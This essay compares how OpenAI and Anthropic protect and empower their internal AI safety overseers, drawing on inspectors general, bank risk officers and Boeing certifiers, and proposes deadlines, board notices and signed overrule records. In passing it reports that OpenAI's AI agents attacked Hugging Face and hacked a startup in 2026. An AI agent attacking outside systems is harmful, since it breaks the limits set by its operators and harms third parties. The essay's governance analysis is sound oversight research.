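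The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises OpenAI's leadership, which can also act without the group. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on 15 April 2025, defines "leadership" as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's chair and members. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint some to retain experience while still bringing in fresh perspectives.

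Gomez and colleagues estimated that major models arrive about every 110 days. At that rate, a member would see roughly three launches before needing reappointment. The chair makes the final decision when the group needs one, so an executive who wanted different recommendations might only have to replace the chair.

The framework does not set grounds for removing a member mid-term, rules on pay, or a minimum number of members. OpenAI describes the SAG as a cross-functional group of its own leaders, so the members presumably have other jobs at the company. If so, someone whose launch they question could also influence their promotion. Leadership is responsible for providing resources for the work under the framework, including any extra safeguards.

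In 2024 Caputo wrote that OpenAI's leadership appointed the group in consultation with the board. The 2025 version of the framework no longer requires this consultation, though executives may still ask the directors for their views.

These rules may soon change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of deployment governance and adds no rules on appointing or removing SAG members. The SAG still existed on 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a process in which it "may" review the company's safety decisions.

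### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's July 2026 policy does not specify who designates the RSO or for how long, who can dismiss the officer or on what grounds, or who sets the officer's pay. The RSO oversees the resources for carrying out the policy but gets no separate budget under it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy protects the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) better than it protects the person who holds it. To abolish the post, Anthropic would have to amend the policy, which requires the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The chief executive and the RSO propose amendments together, so an RSO could refuse to propose one that weakened the post. But the policy does not prevent the chief executive from replacing the RSO with someone willing to propose it.

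In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated anti-retaliation policy that added more ways for staff to report breaches. But an RSO who refuses to approve a risky launch may not be reporting a breach, since a dangerous launch could still comply with every rule.

These gaps matter less if the RSO is hard to dismiss for other reasons. AI Productivity reports that in October 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over as RSO from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. A co-founder has a say in how the founders vote their controlling share and is probably rich enough to ignore a threat to their bonus. A chief executive would find a co-founder much harder to push out than an ordinary employee.

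However, a co-founder has a large personal stake in the company's success, even after pledging to give most of it away. A chief science officer also helps direct the research that an RSO judges. Anthropic has therefore tended to choose people who can stand up to the chief executive but are less independent of the work than an auditor would be. The policy does not require the next RSO to have a founder's standing.

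The table compares the written rules for both offices with those for a US inspector general whom the president appoints.

| | OpenAI's SAG, April 2025 | Anthropic's RSO, July 2026 | Inspector general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Leadership | Not specified | The president, with the Senate's consent |
| Term | One year, renewable | Not specified | No fixed term |
| Removal | No rule | No rule | The president must first give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons |
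| Pay | No rule | No rule | A formula in the statute; no cash bonuses |
| Staff and money | Leadership provides resources | RSO oversees whether resources are sufficient | Separate budget line; the office hires its own staff |

### Caputo's proposal

In October 2024 Caputo proposed giving the SAG and OpenAI's Preparedness team some of the protections of an independent government agency. The board would have to ratify appointments instead of only offering an opinion on them. Members would be protected from removal. OpenAI would also set aside money for the groups, and this money would not depend on the company's continued growth, so that members could stand up to the chief executive without fearing for their livelihoods.

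OpenAI's board relied on the SAG for the information it needed to check the chief executive, but the chief executive chose the SAG's members. To fix this, Caputo proposed that the groups get their authority from the board and report to it directly.

Caputo accepts that regulation would add friction, weaken executives and leave less money for delivering AI's benefits. At OpenAI the added friction might be fairly small, because the company already sends covered launches through the SAG. Greater job security for SAG members would cause delay mainly by leading them to raise objections they would otherwise have withheld, and OpenAI needs to hear those objections.

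A member who is protected from removal can also be wrong. If a company can't replace an overcautious reviewer for years, its managers have a strong reason to avoid sending work to the group.

Caputo does not define the grounds for removal, so a developer would have to write them carefully. The statute for the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition, lets a president remove commissioners for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A chief executive could easily describe a month's delay as inefficiency. The developer would need to state that disagreement about a model's safety is not a ground for removal, and let directors outside management judge any dispute.

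### The dismissals of 2025

Congress tried to protect inspectors general with several of the same measures. The president must choose them for integrity and for skill in fields such as auditing, without regard to party. The statute sets their salaries and bars cash bonuses, so a department head can't reward a mild report. If the president requests too little money for an office, its inspector general can tell Congress. The statute has never limited the grounds for removal, but since 2022 the president has had to give Congress detailed, case-specific reasons 30 days before removing an inspector general.

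On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing changing priorities, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the president had broken the law but declined to reinstate the eight. She reasoned that they could not show the irreparable harm needed for reinstatement, because the president could notify Congress and lawfully dismiss them again 30 days later.

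The notice rule did not keep any of the eight in office, even though they won on the main legal point. Congress's control of the budget has limits too. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld money Congress had provided for the council that supports inspectors general across the government. It released some of the money weeks later, after senators from the president's party objected.

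The FTC, which Caputo also cited as a model, had stronger statutory protection. In March 2025 the president fired its two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of the grounds in the statute. The letters dismissing them called their continued service "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026).

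On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the firings by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Court overturned *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), another FTC case, which had let Congress shield members of certain agencies from dismissal at will (CBS News, *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*). National Law Review quotes the Court as leaving room for protection only at an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". In an order in May 2025, the Court had singled out the Federal Reserve as a uniquely structured, quasi-private body.

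*Slaughter* concerned limits on the grounds for dismissal, so it did not directly settle whether Congress can require notice before a president removes an inspector general. But the Court declared that the president may remove subordinates at will, which gives the government a stronger argument against the notice rule.

The ruling rests on the president's constitutional powers, so it does not stop a company from protecting its own officers. A developer's charter could require a board vote before anyone dismisses the head of safety. If the chief executive skipped the vote, a Delaware court could treat the dismissal as invalid. A developer may be able to give a safety officer firmer protection than Congress can now give an FTC commissioner, although the directors would have to be willing to use it.

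### Pay and standing at banks

The best statistical evidence on the standing of an oversight officer comes from banking. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the finance researchers Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied just over 70 large US bank holding companies. They built an index from six facts about each bank:

- whether it had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
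- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives;
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent member with banking experience;
- how often that committee met.

They then compared the index with measures such as tail risk, which they calculated from the fall in a bank's shares on its worst 5 per cent of trading days each year. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk and higher profits relative to assets the next year.

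This is encouraging, but the link may not be causal, because a cautious bank may both pay its risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem, without eliminating it, by using earlier scores to predict later risk and comparing each bank with itself over time. Their index also combines pay with several other factors, so it can't show that a raise alone would make a bank safer. Share prices also don't measure the harm a bank does to people other than its shareholders, and that kind of harm is the main concern with AI.

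By contrast, in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found that banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of some risky new derivatives. They argued that the officers tried to maximise returns for a given level of risk, and that other managers felt freer to take risks once someone else was responsible for managing them. The two results are compatible, since Ellul and Yerramilli measured the officer's standing as well as whether the job existed. A developer that creates a safety post but gives its holder little standing may end up taking more risks.

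The same index would be hard to build for AI developers, because they publish little about what safety staff earn. OpenAI advertised its head of preparedness job at $555,000 plus equity. That is a large salary, but it is weak evidence of the holder's standing without the pay of the heads of research and product for comparison. Anthropic is now a public company and must disclose the pay of its top executives, so investors can at least check whether the RSO is among them.

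### Boeing's certifying employees

Boeing's certifying staff resemble an AI developer's safety reviewers more closely than bank executives do. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, authorises some Boeing employees to approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers for this work, and they reported to the agency. Since 2009 Boeing has selected and managed the people who do it.

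A House of Representatives committee investigated the system after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Its 2020 report cites an internal survey that Boeing conducted in 2016, while the aircraft was being certified. Among the certifying employees who responded, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In August 2020 the FAA proposed fines of about $1.25 million, alleging in part that Boeing managers in South Carolina had put undue pressure on certifying staff.

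Boeing later changed who supervised these employees. In February 2024, an expert panel required by Congress reported that the change had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that help decide whom the company furloughs. The panel had reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews.

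Neither the survey nor the panel measured how often pressure changed a technical decision, and some staff may call an ordinary deadline undue pressure. But the panel's finding applies to AI developers too. If a member of the SAG reports to the group's chair on safety but depends on a product executive for a raise, a new reporting line will solve only part of the problem.

### OpenAI's computing pledge

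In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. The company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to aligning superintelligence.

Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

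Five US senators then asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team", and that it was still upholding it.

The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI. It described Superalignment as the company's main research bet, but it also said that many teams would contribute, and it did not promise the computing power to Superalignment alone. However, the announcement limited the pledge to aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI's reply to the senators described it as covering AI safety in general. Under that broader description, tests of whether today's chatbot gives dangerous answers could count towards the total.

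The pledge was also smaller than many readers assumed, because it covered a share of only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company had 100 units of capacity that month and doubled it every year, it would have 1,600 units by July 2027. Setting aside 20 units throughout would take 20 per cent of its capacity at the start but only 1.25 per cent at the end.

OpenAI pledged computing power to its safety teams over four years but never specified how much it would provide each year. Because the four years do not end until July 2027, it could have given the teams very little in 2024 and still claimed to be on course. Such a pledge is of little use to researchers who need chips this month. A useful pledge would give a named team a share of current capacity and a monthly minimum, and let the team decide how to use it. The board could then check each month whether the team had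 received what it was promised.

Caputo's separate fund would not fully solve this. It could pay for staff and outside computing power, but for security reasons a developer will rarely let anyone run an unreleased model outside its own systems. The safety team would still need the company's chips.

### Teams that OpenAI dissolved or reorganised

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after creating it, and moved some members to other groups, according to Carrier Management (2024). The company said it wanted to integrate the work more deeply across its research. In October 2024, OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AI that matches human abilities. The team's head, Miles Brundage, had decided to leave and do research independently.

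The largest dispute concerns the Preparedness team, whose work the SAG relies on. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly called the change streamlining. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks.

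OpenAI denies that it disbanded its Preparedness team. It told TNW that it has research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW points out that both accounts agree the work is divided by subject. They differ mainly on whether OpenAI still has a Preparedness team when each subject has its own leader.

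The case for the new arrangement is reasonable. TNW notes that people can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, while specialists who sit with the engineers may notice problems sooner. OpenAI's later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra also supports it. But the specialists may come to share the engineers' priorities, and each has more difficulty seeing how a cyber risk and a self-improvement risk might combine.

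The head of preparedness role has also been unstable. OpenAI reassigned an earlier holder, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused ‘Head of Preparedness’*. Dylan Scandinaro held the post for around five months before moving to study the implications of self-improving AI. That work is important and may suit Scandinaro better, but such turnover gives whoever holds the post little time to learn which teams are slow to share bad results, or to build enough support to oppose a launch.

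Other safety leaders had recently left OpenAI as of mid-August, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, according to Axios. The departures don't show that OpenAI pushed anyone out, since people can leave for many reasons, including better offers.

TNW found no sign that anyone lost a job when OpenAI reorganised Preparedness. A rule against dismissal without cause would not have prevented the change, so Caputo's removal protection would also need to cover reassignment and the abolition of a team. A developer could require its board to vote before management dissolves an oversight team or moves its head. OpenAI already presents material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework to the Safety and Security Committee and publishes the reasons within 30 days, but the framework has no equivalent procedure for changes to the safety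 teams.

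## How disputes over these powers are decided

An AI developer can sue a chip supplier for delivering late, but its safety team can't sue its training team over late test records, because both teams belong to the same company. They have to take the dispute to a manager they share, and perhaps from there to the chief executive or the board.

The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Comparative Economic Organization* (1991) that firms and markets each depend on their own kind of contract law. Courts will hear disputes between two companies over price, delay or quality, but they normally refuse to hear the same disputes between two divisions of one company. Under this rule, which Williamson called forbearance, a company's hierarchy has the final say in its internal disputes.

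One reason for the rule is that the people inside a company know the facts of the dispute and which solutions would work, and they could explain this to a judge only at great expense. Williamson, in *Economics of governance*, cites the legal scholar Marc Galanter, who argued that the people in a dispute can often devise a better solution than professionals who apply general rules with limited knowledge. A judge might need weeks of expert testimony to decide whether a safety test had used the right prompts, and by then the developer might have replaced the model.

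The other reason is that if every team could appeal to a court, a chief executive's orders would have little force, and the company would work like a group of separate contractors. In his Nobel prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) argued that a hierarchy works better than a simple contract when two sides depend heavily on each other and something unexpected happens. Safety and training teams fit that description. The safety team builds its tests around models that only its company has, and the company can't responsibly launch those models without the tests.

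These are good reasons to keep courts out of most internal disputes, but they don't make the company's final decision-maker impartial. A chief executive who settles a dispute over a launch understands it better than a court would, but also has more to gain from the launch. People outside the company have no part in the decision, though they could suffer much of the harm from a dangerous model.

Forbearance has exceptions. Delaware courts normally defer to directors' business decisions, but not when they find fraud, illegality or a serious conflict of interest. Employees can sue over their own dismissal or pay. Delaware's corporation statute also lets courts decide a few internal disputes. Under section 220, a director can sue for the company's books and records if the company refuses to provide them. Under section 225, the Court of Chancery can decide who validly holds office as a director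 or officer.

If management withheld test results, a director on a safety committee could ask a court for them, but a head of safety who is not a director normally could not. This is a practical reason to have a director join an important request for information.

### Three kinds of dispute

Disputes between an oversight office and another team are usually about coverage, access or risk. A coverage dispute is about whether the office gets to review something, as in OpenAI's quarrel over whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go through its joint review with Microsoft. In an access dispute, the office wants records that another team won't hand over. In a risk dispute, both sides have the same evidence but disagree about whether the danger that remains after safeguards is acceptable.

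A team that expects to lose an argument about a model's risk has a reason to dispute whether the office can review the model. If the team persuades the company that a new model is only a minor update, the office will not review it and may never learn what it would have objected to. Refusing the office access has a similar effect, because the office must then argue about the risk without the evidence.

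The three kinds of dispute also need different judges. Someone who knows little about AI can often settle a coverage dispute by reading the policy, and can apply the same reading next time. An access dispute often allows a compromise, such as letting the auditor read the records in a secure room. Disputes about residual risk are harder to settle, because two competent people can agree that a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and still disagree about whether to release it. The company has to name someone to make that choice and be accountable for it.

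### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risk. Its examples include every frontier model meant for release, powerful agents that only employees use, and significant changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights. If it is unclear whether a model is covered, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes the final decision.

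This power is useful, but it depends on someone noticing that a case is unclear. A product team confident that its release is a minor update may never ask the SAG. The framework also makes OpenAI's leaders responsible for "all final decisions" and lets them act without the SAG. If the SAG ruled that a model was covered and the chief executive disagreed, each could cite a clause giving them the last word. A lawyer might argue that the specific clause on coverage should prevail over the general one on final decisions, but the framework doesn't assign anyone to settle the dispute.

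The framework has no procedure for access disputes. The SAG is supposed to review "all other relevant materials" and can ask for a deep dive, an extra investigation that may include any activity the group requests. But the framework sets no deadline for complying with a request and states no penalty for refusing one. If a team refused, the SAG would presumably have to complain to leadership.

When the SAG reviews residual risk, it can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose better ones. It must try to keep its proposals targeted and as undisruptive as possible. Leadership then decides whether to launch and accepts any remaining risk.

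OpenAI added that the SAG cannot "filibuster", meaning it can't block a decision by failing to finish its review. This is sensible, since an advisory group could otherwise veto decisions by asking endless questions. But the clause lets leadership proceed without the SAG whether the group is stalling or still waiting for another team's records.

The board may reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions. By September 2024 the committee had reviewed the safety evaluations of the model o1-preview before its launch, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*, so directors can get involved before a release. But the framework does not require anyone to tell directors that leadership has rejected a recommendation from the SAG. It gives the committee "visibility into processes", which the committee must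 use to find the disputed decision itself.

It is also no longer obvious which board the framework refers to. OpenAI wrote it before the restructuring of October 2025, which left the Foundation and the operating company with separate boards. The framework most naturally refers to the Foundation's board, because the committee belongs to that board. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) describes the committee itself as "supposedly" having an effective approval right over the company's actions, including the power to halt a release. Under the framework, however, the committee reviews decisions and only the board can reverse them.

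OpenAI's first draft left less to leadership's judgment. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) reported that OpenAI planned to score each model's risk after safeguards on a four-level scale. It could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. The board had a veto. A product manager could still have disputed a model's score, but not the restrictions that followed from it. Under the 2025 version, the test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This is harder to game with a convenient test result, but it gives whoever makes the final decision much more discretion.

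OpenAI's leadership may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The board doesn't have to approve the change.

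OpenAI keeps a record of the SAG's decisions and reasoning. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 bars deployment if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It also requires a written justification for accepting the risk, which must include the foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. This is useful because staff can later check whether those conditions have arisen. But neither framework requires leadership to answer the SAG's objections point by point, so an executive could write an honest justification that never mentions the strongest objection.

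### The revision OpenAI promised

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December. When OpenAI classified its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, it still linked to its announcement of the April 2025 version.

Astra had already exposed a gap in that version. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as a commitment to pause development once a model reached that level. In August, however, some training of Astra continued in environments that met OpenAI's new security requirements, while many other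 workloads stayed on hold.

OpenAI could argue in its defense that it had not yet confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and had begun to define the stronger requirements. A safety officer could reply that OpenAI already thought Astra might be Critical, and that "halt" should be read literally. The SAG has the final say on whether a model is covered, but the framework gives nobody outside leadership the final say on what the halt clause requires.

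In November, OpenAI described a procedure that could fill part of this gap. Under it, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before outside release, so staff need approval to move a model forward. But OpenAI did not say who gives that approval. It wrote only that the SAG "may" review the decision, whereas under the April 2025 framework the SAG reviews every covered deployment. Until OpenAI publishes the revised text, it is unclear whether November's wording is a loose summary or a new rule.

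### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) could settle many coverage disputes by interpreting the policy. For example, Anthropic's risk reports must cover an internal model if the company has determined that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models. If a research lead called the difference small, the RSO could rule that it was significant.

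Staff can also raise questions before a dispute starts. In March 2026, Anthropic announced a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. For example, an engineer who is unsure whether a planned change needs review can use it without accusing anyone of breaking the rules.

Disputes about residual risk go to the chief executive and the RSO, who jointly make the "ultimate determination" on each risk report and what follows from it.

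The policy has no rule for settling a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. The most natural reading is that both must approve, which would give each of them a veto. But the chief executive might argue that a superior has the final say when two officials disagree. The RSO could answer that interpreting the policy is the RSO's job, and then interpret it as requiring both approvals. That would be a strong argument under the policy, but the chief executive might be able to replace the RSO.

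Even a successful veto of a risk report might not stop a model launch, because Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each new model. If the two officials deadlocked over a report, models already in use would keep running, and the most immediate consequence might be a late report. To hold a particular launch, the RSO would do better to rely on a separate duty under the policy to approve relevant development and deployment decisions.

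The board could settle the disagreement under its ordinary corporate powers, but it might not learn of it. The two officials have to notify the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they approve a report, so they wouldn't have to notify either body of a deadlock. Anthropic could fix this by adding one sentence that requires both officials to tell the board within two days of a disagreement they can't resolve.

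The board and the trust must also approve a risk report when the argument that rivals already pose similar risks plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead. Suppose Anthropic found that its new model could help someone make a chemical weapon, but wanted to release it because two rival models could do the same. The chief executive and the RSO could not approve the risk report on their own.

This trigger is well chosen, because a company under commercial pressure will find the argument about rivals tempting. It is stricter than OpenAI's rule for relaxing safeguards, which doesn't require the board's approval. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a major role, so that decision probably falls to the RSO. If the report gives four reasons for release and only one concerns rivals, the RSO could reasonably decide either way.

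Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 version, describe a similar problem with the older policy, which let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was moving ahead without equivalent ones. This could have encouraged the company to argue that its own model added little risk even when it added a lot. They suggest that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying any model above a set capability level. Executives could still dispute whether a model had reached that level, but they couldn't avoid the board by choosing a different justification.

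One clause in the policy settles disagreements without a tie-break. For its most capable models, Anthropic must get an outside review if the public version of a risk report leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide that this has happened, so the RSO can trigger a review even if the chief executive disagrees. Anthropic could use the same approach for delaying a launch, although a mistaken delay would do much more harm than an unnecessary review.

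### The inspector general and the word "all"

Government offices have access disputes too. One at the US Justice Department lasted about six years and concerned the words "all records" in the Inspector General Act. In 2010, lawyers at the FBI, which is part of the department, began to withhold some records from the department's inspector general. They argued that three other laws restricted who could see grand jury evidence, intercepted communications and certain consumer credit information.

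The inspector general had to ask permission from the leaders of the department it was investigating. They usually gave it in the end, but FBI lawyers often delayed the inspector general's work by reviewing documents before releasing them.

In 2014 the deputy attorney general, James Cole, asked the department's Office of Legal Counsel to settle the question. This office interprets the law for the executive branch, and agencies treat its opinions as binding. In its opinion of 20 July 2015, the office concluded that the three secrecy laws allowed the inspector general to see the material in most circumstances, but not all. For example, the inspector general might not be allowed to see wiretap material for an inquiry with little or no connection to criminal law enforcement. The office reasoned that Congress had not stated clearly enough that "all records" overrode the specific protections in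 the secrecy laws.

This argument was respectable, since courts often prefer a specific law to a general one. Michael Horowitz, the inspector general, argued that Congress had meant the law as written. But he had little prospect of suing his own department, and another office of that department had issued the final legal ruling within the executive branch. Up to this point, the dispute went much as Williamson would have predicted for a company.

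Horowitz could also go to Congress, which had created his office and received his reports. In December 2015 Congress added a clause to the department's annual funding law that barred the department from using the money to deny its inspector general timely access to records. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded the following April that the clause allowed the department to hand over the protected records. The Inspector General Empowerment Act, which President Obama signed on 16 December 2016, made the change permanent and extended it to all inspectors general, so that only a law that expressly names inspectors general can limit their access.

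Congress kept a special procedure for grand jury evidence. Inspectors general outside the Justice Department still need the attorney general's consent to see it, but the attorney general must answer within 15 days and can refuse only on listed grounds, such as a serious threat to national security. The Justice Department's own inspector general is exempt.

Almost 17 months passed between the legal opinion and the permanent statute, which is far too long for a dispute about an AI launch. A company's board could make a similar change in one meeting by adding a sentence to the audit charter that exempts auditors from any internal confidentiality rule that doesn't name them. The general counsel could then no longer use a broadly worded secrecy policy to keep logs from an auditor. But the same board, or a later one, could remove the sentence just as quickly.

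### A hypothetical refusal

In a hypothetical case, an auditor is checking a model due to launch in 21 days. She asks for the logs of a training run because she suspects that staff discarded some bad test results. The head of research refuses on security grounds, because the logs reveal training methods that would be very valuable to a rival. She offers to read them in a secure room without copying anything, and he refuses again.

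**At OpenAI.** Suppose she works for the SAG, under the April 2025 framework.

1. The head of research might first argue that the model is a minor update. The SAG can reject that argument, because it decides doubtful cases of coverage.
2. The SAG asks for the logs as part of a deep dive. He still refuses, and no clause sets a deadline for him to comply.
3. The SAG takes the refusal to leadership. The chief executive can delegate that role, and the framework does not bar delegating it to the head of research.
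4. If leadership supports him, the SAG can report that it lacks the evidence to be confident in the safeguards. Leadership can launch the model anyway.
5. The Safety and Security Committee can demand the information from leadership, and the board can reverse the launch decision. But someone has to tell them about the dispute, and they have to act before day 21.

Leadership might offer a compromise at the third step, perhaps like the terms OpenAI gave four outside organisations in November 2026. Those organisations' staff work inside OpenAI as "embedded assessors" but can't read its internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts assessors from Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI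 replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. On similar terms, the auditor might get an approved extract of the logs and an interview with an approved engineer, but neither would reliably reveal a discarded test.

**At Anthropic.** Suppose she works for the RSO, under the July 2026 policy.

1. The RSO decides that the model falls under the policy and that reviewing it properly requires the logs.
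2. The head of research replies that the policy contains no express right to logs. The RSO can answer that interpreting the policy is the RSO's responsibility, but can't point to a clause that orders him to comply.
3. The RSO declines to approve the launch without the logs. This gives the head of research a reason to compromise, since he wants the model released on time.
4. He appeals to the chief executive, who thinks the launch should go ahead. The policy has no rule for breaking the deadlock and doesn't require anyone to notify the board.
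5. The auditor can file a noncompliance report, but unless the company quickly substantiates it and finds a material safety risk, the board might not hear of it until after the launch.

The trust could also ask for an outside review of the relevant risk report, but under the policy the reviewers receive the report without the logs it is based on. They normally have 30 days to comment, longer than the auditor has.

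**In a federal department.** Suppose a department has trained the model itself, and she works for its inspector general.

1. The inspector general decides to audit the model. In most departments, the secretary can't stop the audit.
2. She cites her statutory right to the department's records. The head of research can insist on secure handling and a suitable clearance, but a general appeal to security is not enough for a refusal.
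3. If he still refuses, the inspector general reports him to the secretary, who can order him to comply.
4. If the secretary supports him, the inspector general can tell Congress. For a particularly serious problem, the inspector general can send the secretary a report that the secretary must pass to Congress within seven days.
5. The secretary can launch the model on day 21 anyway, because the inspector general has no power to stop it.

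The federal auditor has by far the best claim to the logs, but might read them only after the model is in use. Anthropic's auditor has a weaker claim to the logs but a better chance of delaying the launch, provided the chief executive accepts that the RSO's approval is necessary. An auditor at OpenAI could get the logs and a delay within an hour if leadership agreed with her. If leadership disagreed and the board didn't step in, she would get neither.

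### Making it costly to overrule

A company can leave the final decision with its chief executive and still make it uncomfortable to overrule the safety office. Britain has a similar arrangement for public spending. The senior official in each government department answers personally to Parliament for how the department uses its money. If a minister wants to spend money in a way that the official considers improper, unworkable or poor value, the official asks for a written order, called a ministerial direction. The official must then carry out the order, but sends a copy to the head of the National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament.

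In June 2015 Richard Heaton, the senior official at the Cabinet Office, asked for a ministerial direction before paying £3 million to Kids Company, a children's charity whose finances worried him. Two ministers directed him to pay. The charity closed in August, within days of receiving the money. The procedure didn't prevent a bad decision, but Parliament knew who had made it and what advice they had rejected.

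An AI developer could require a chief executive who overrules the head of safety to sign a document that states the objection and the reasons for rejecting it. The head of safety should write the summary of the objection, because otherwise the chief executive could answer a weaker version of it.

Let $G$ be what the chief executive expects the company to gain by launching on time, $p$ the probability the chief executive assigns to the safety office being right, and $L$ the company's loss if it is. Let $K$ be the cost, in trouble and reputation, of overruling the office. A chief executive who cares only about the company will overrule the office when

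$$G > pL + K$$

Suppose $G$ is $50 million, $L$ is $400 million and $p$ is 10 per cent. The expected loss is $40 million, which is less than $G$, so the chief executive launches. If the chief executive must also sign a public explanation, and dislikes doing so as much as losing $15 million, the total rises to $55 million and the chief executive accepts the delay. If $p$ is only 1 per cent, the total is $19 million and the launch goes ahead. Having to sign therefore changes close decisions but still lets the chief executive dismiss an objection that looks plainly wrong.

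But $L$ includes only the company's own losses. If a disaster would also do $2 billion of harm to other people, a 10 per cent chance of it is an expected $200 million of harm, and an embarrassment worth $15 million is much too small to reflect that. Written reasons are therefore a poor substitute for a veto when the danger is that large.

Deadlines would limit how long the head of research could stall. The company could give him two working days to hand over the logs or explain his refusal, and give the chief executive three more to decide. The auditor would have an answer within a week, with about two weeks left before launch. The safety office also needs a deadline, which would address OpenAI's concern about filibustering. If the office had all its evidence but still hadn't reported after ten days, the decision could pass to the board's safety committee.

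The board should receive an automatic notice whenever someone refuses a request for records or overrules a recommendation. If an executive decides which disputes are important enough to report, the most embarrassing ones are the least likely to reach the directors. US securities law has a similar rule for outside auditors. When a public company changes its auditor, it must file a notice within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements, and the former auditor must state publicly whether the company's account is right. A developer could let a departing head of safety send the board a similar statement. Directors will stop reading the automatic notices if they get 50 a week, so the rule should exclude minor disputes, such as arguments about the wording of a test.

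The strongest of these designs makes no launch the default. The company would wait if the logs were missing on launch day or if the two officials still disagreed. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it held back training runs that didn't meet its new security requirements. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said people could not proceed with their work for "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

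That quotation also shows the drawbacks of a default. It can idle hundreds of people over a dispute that turns out to be trivial, and the safety office may be tempted to use it as a bargaining tool. Williamson's argument supports this objection. Companies can respond quickly to surprises because one person can give an order that everyone follows, and a developer that required a hearing for every order would lose that advantage. The extra steps should therefore apply to only a few decisions, such as a launch, a large training run or a refusal to give an auditor records.

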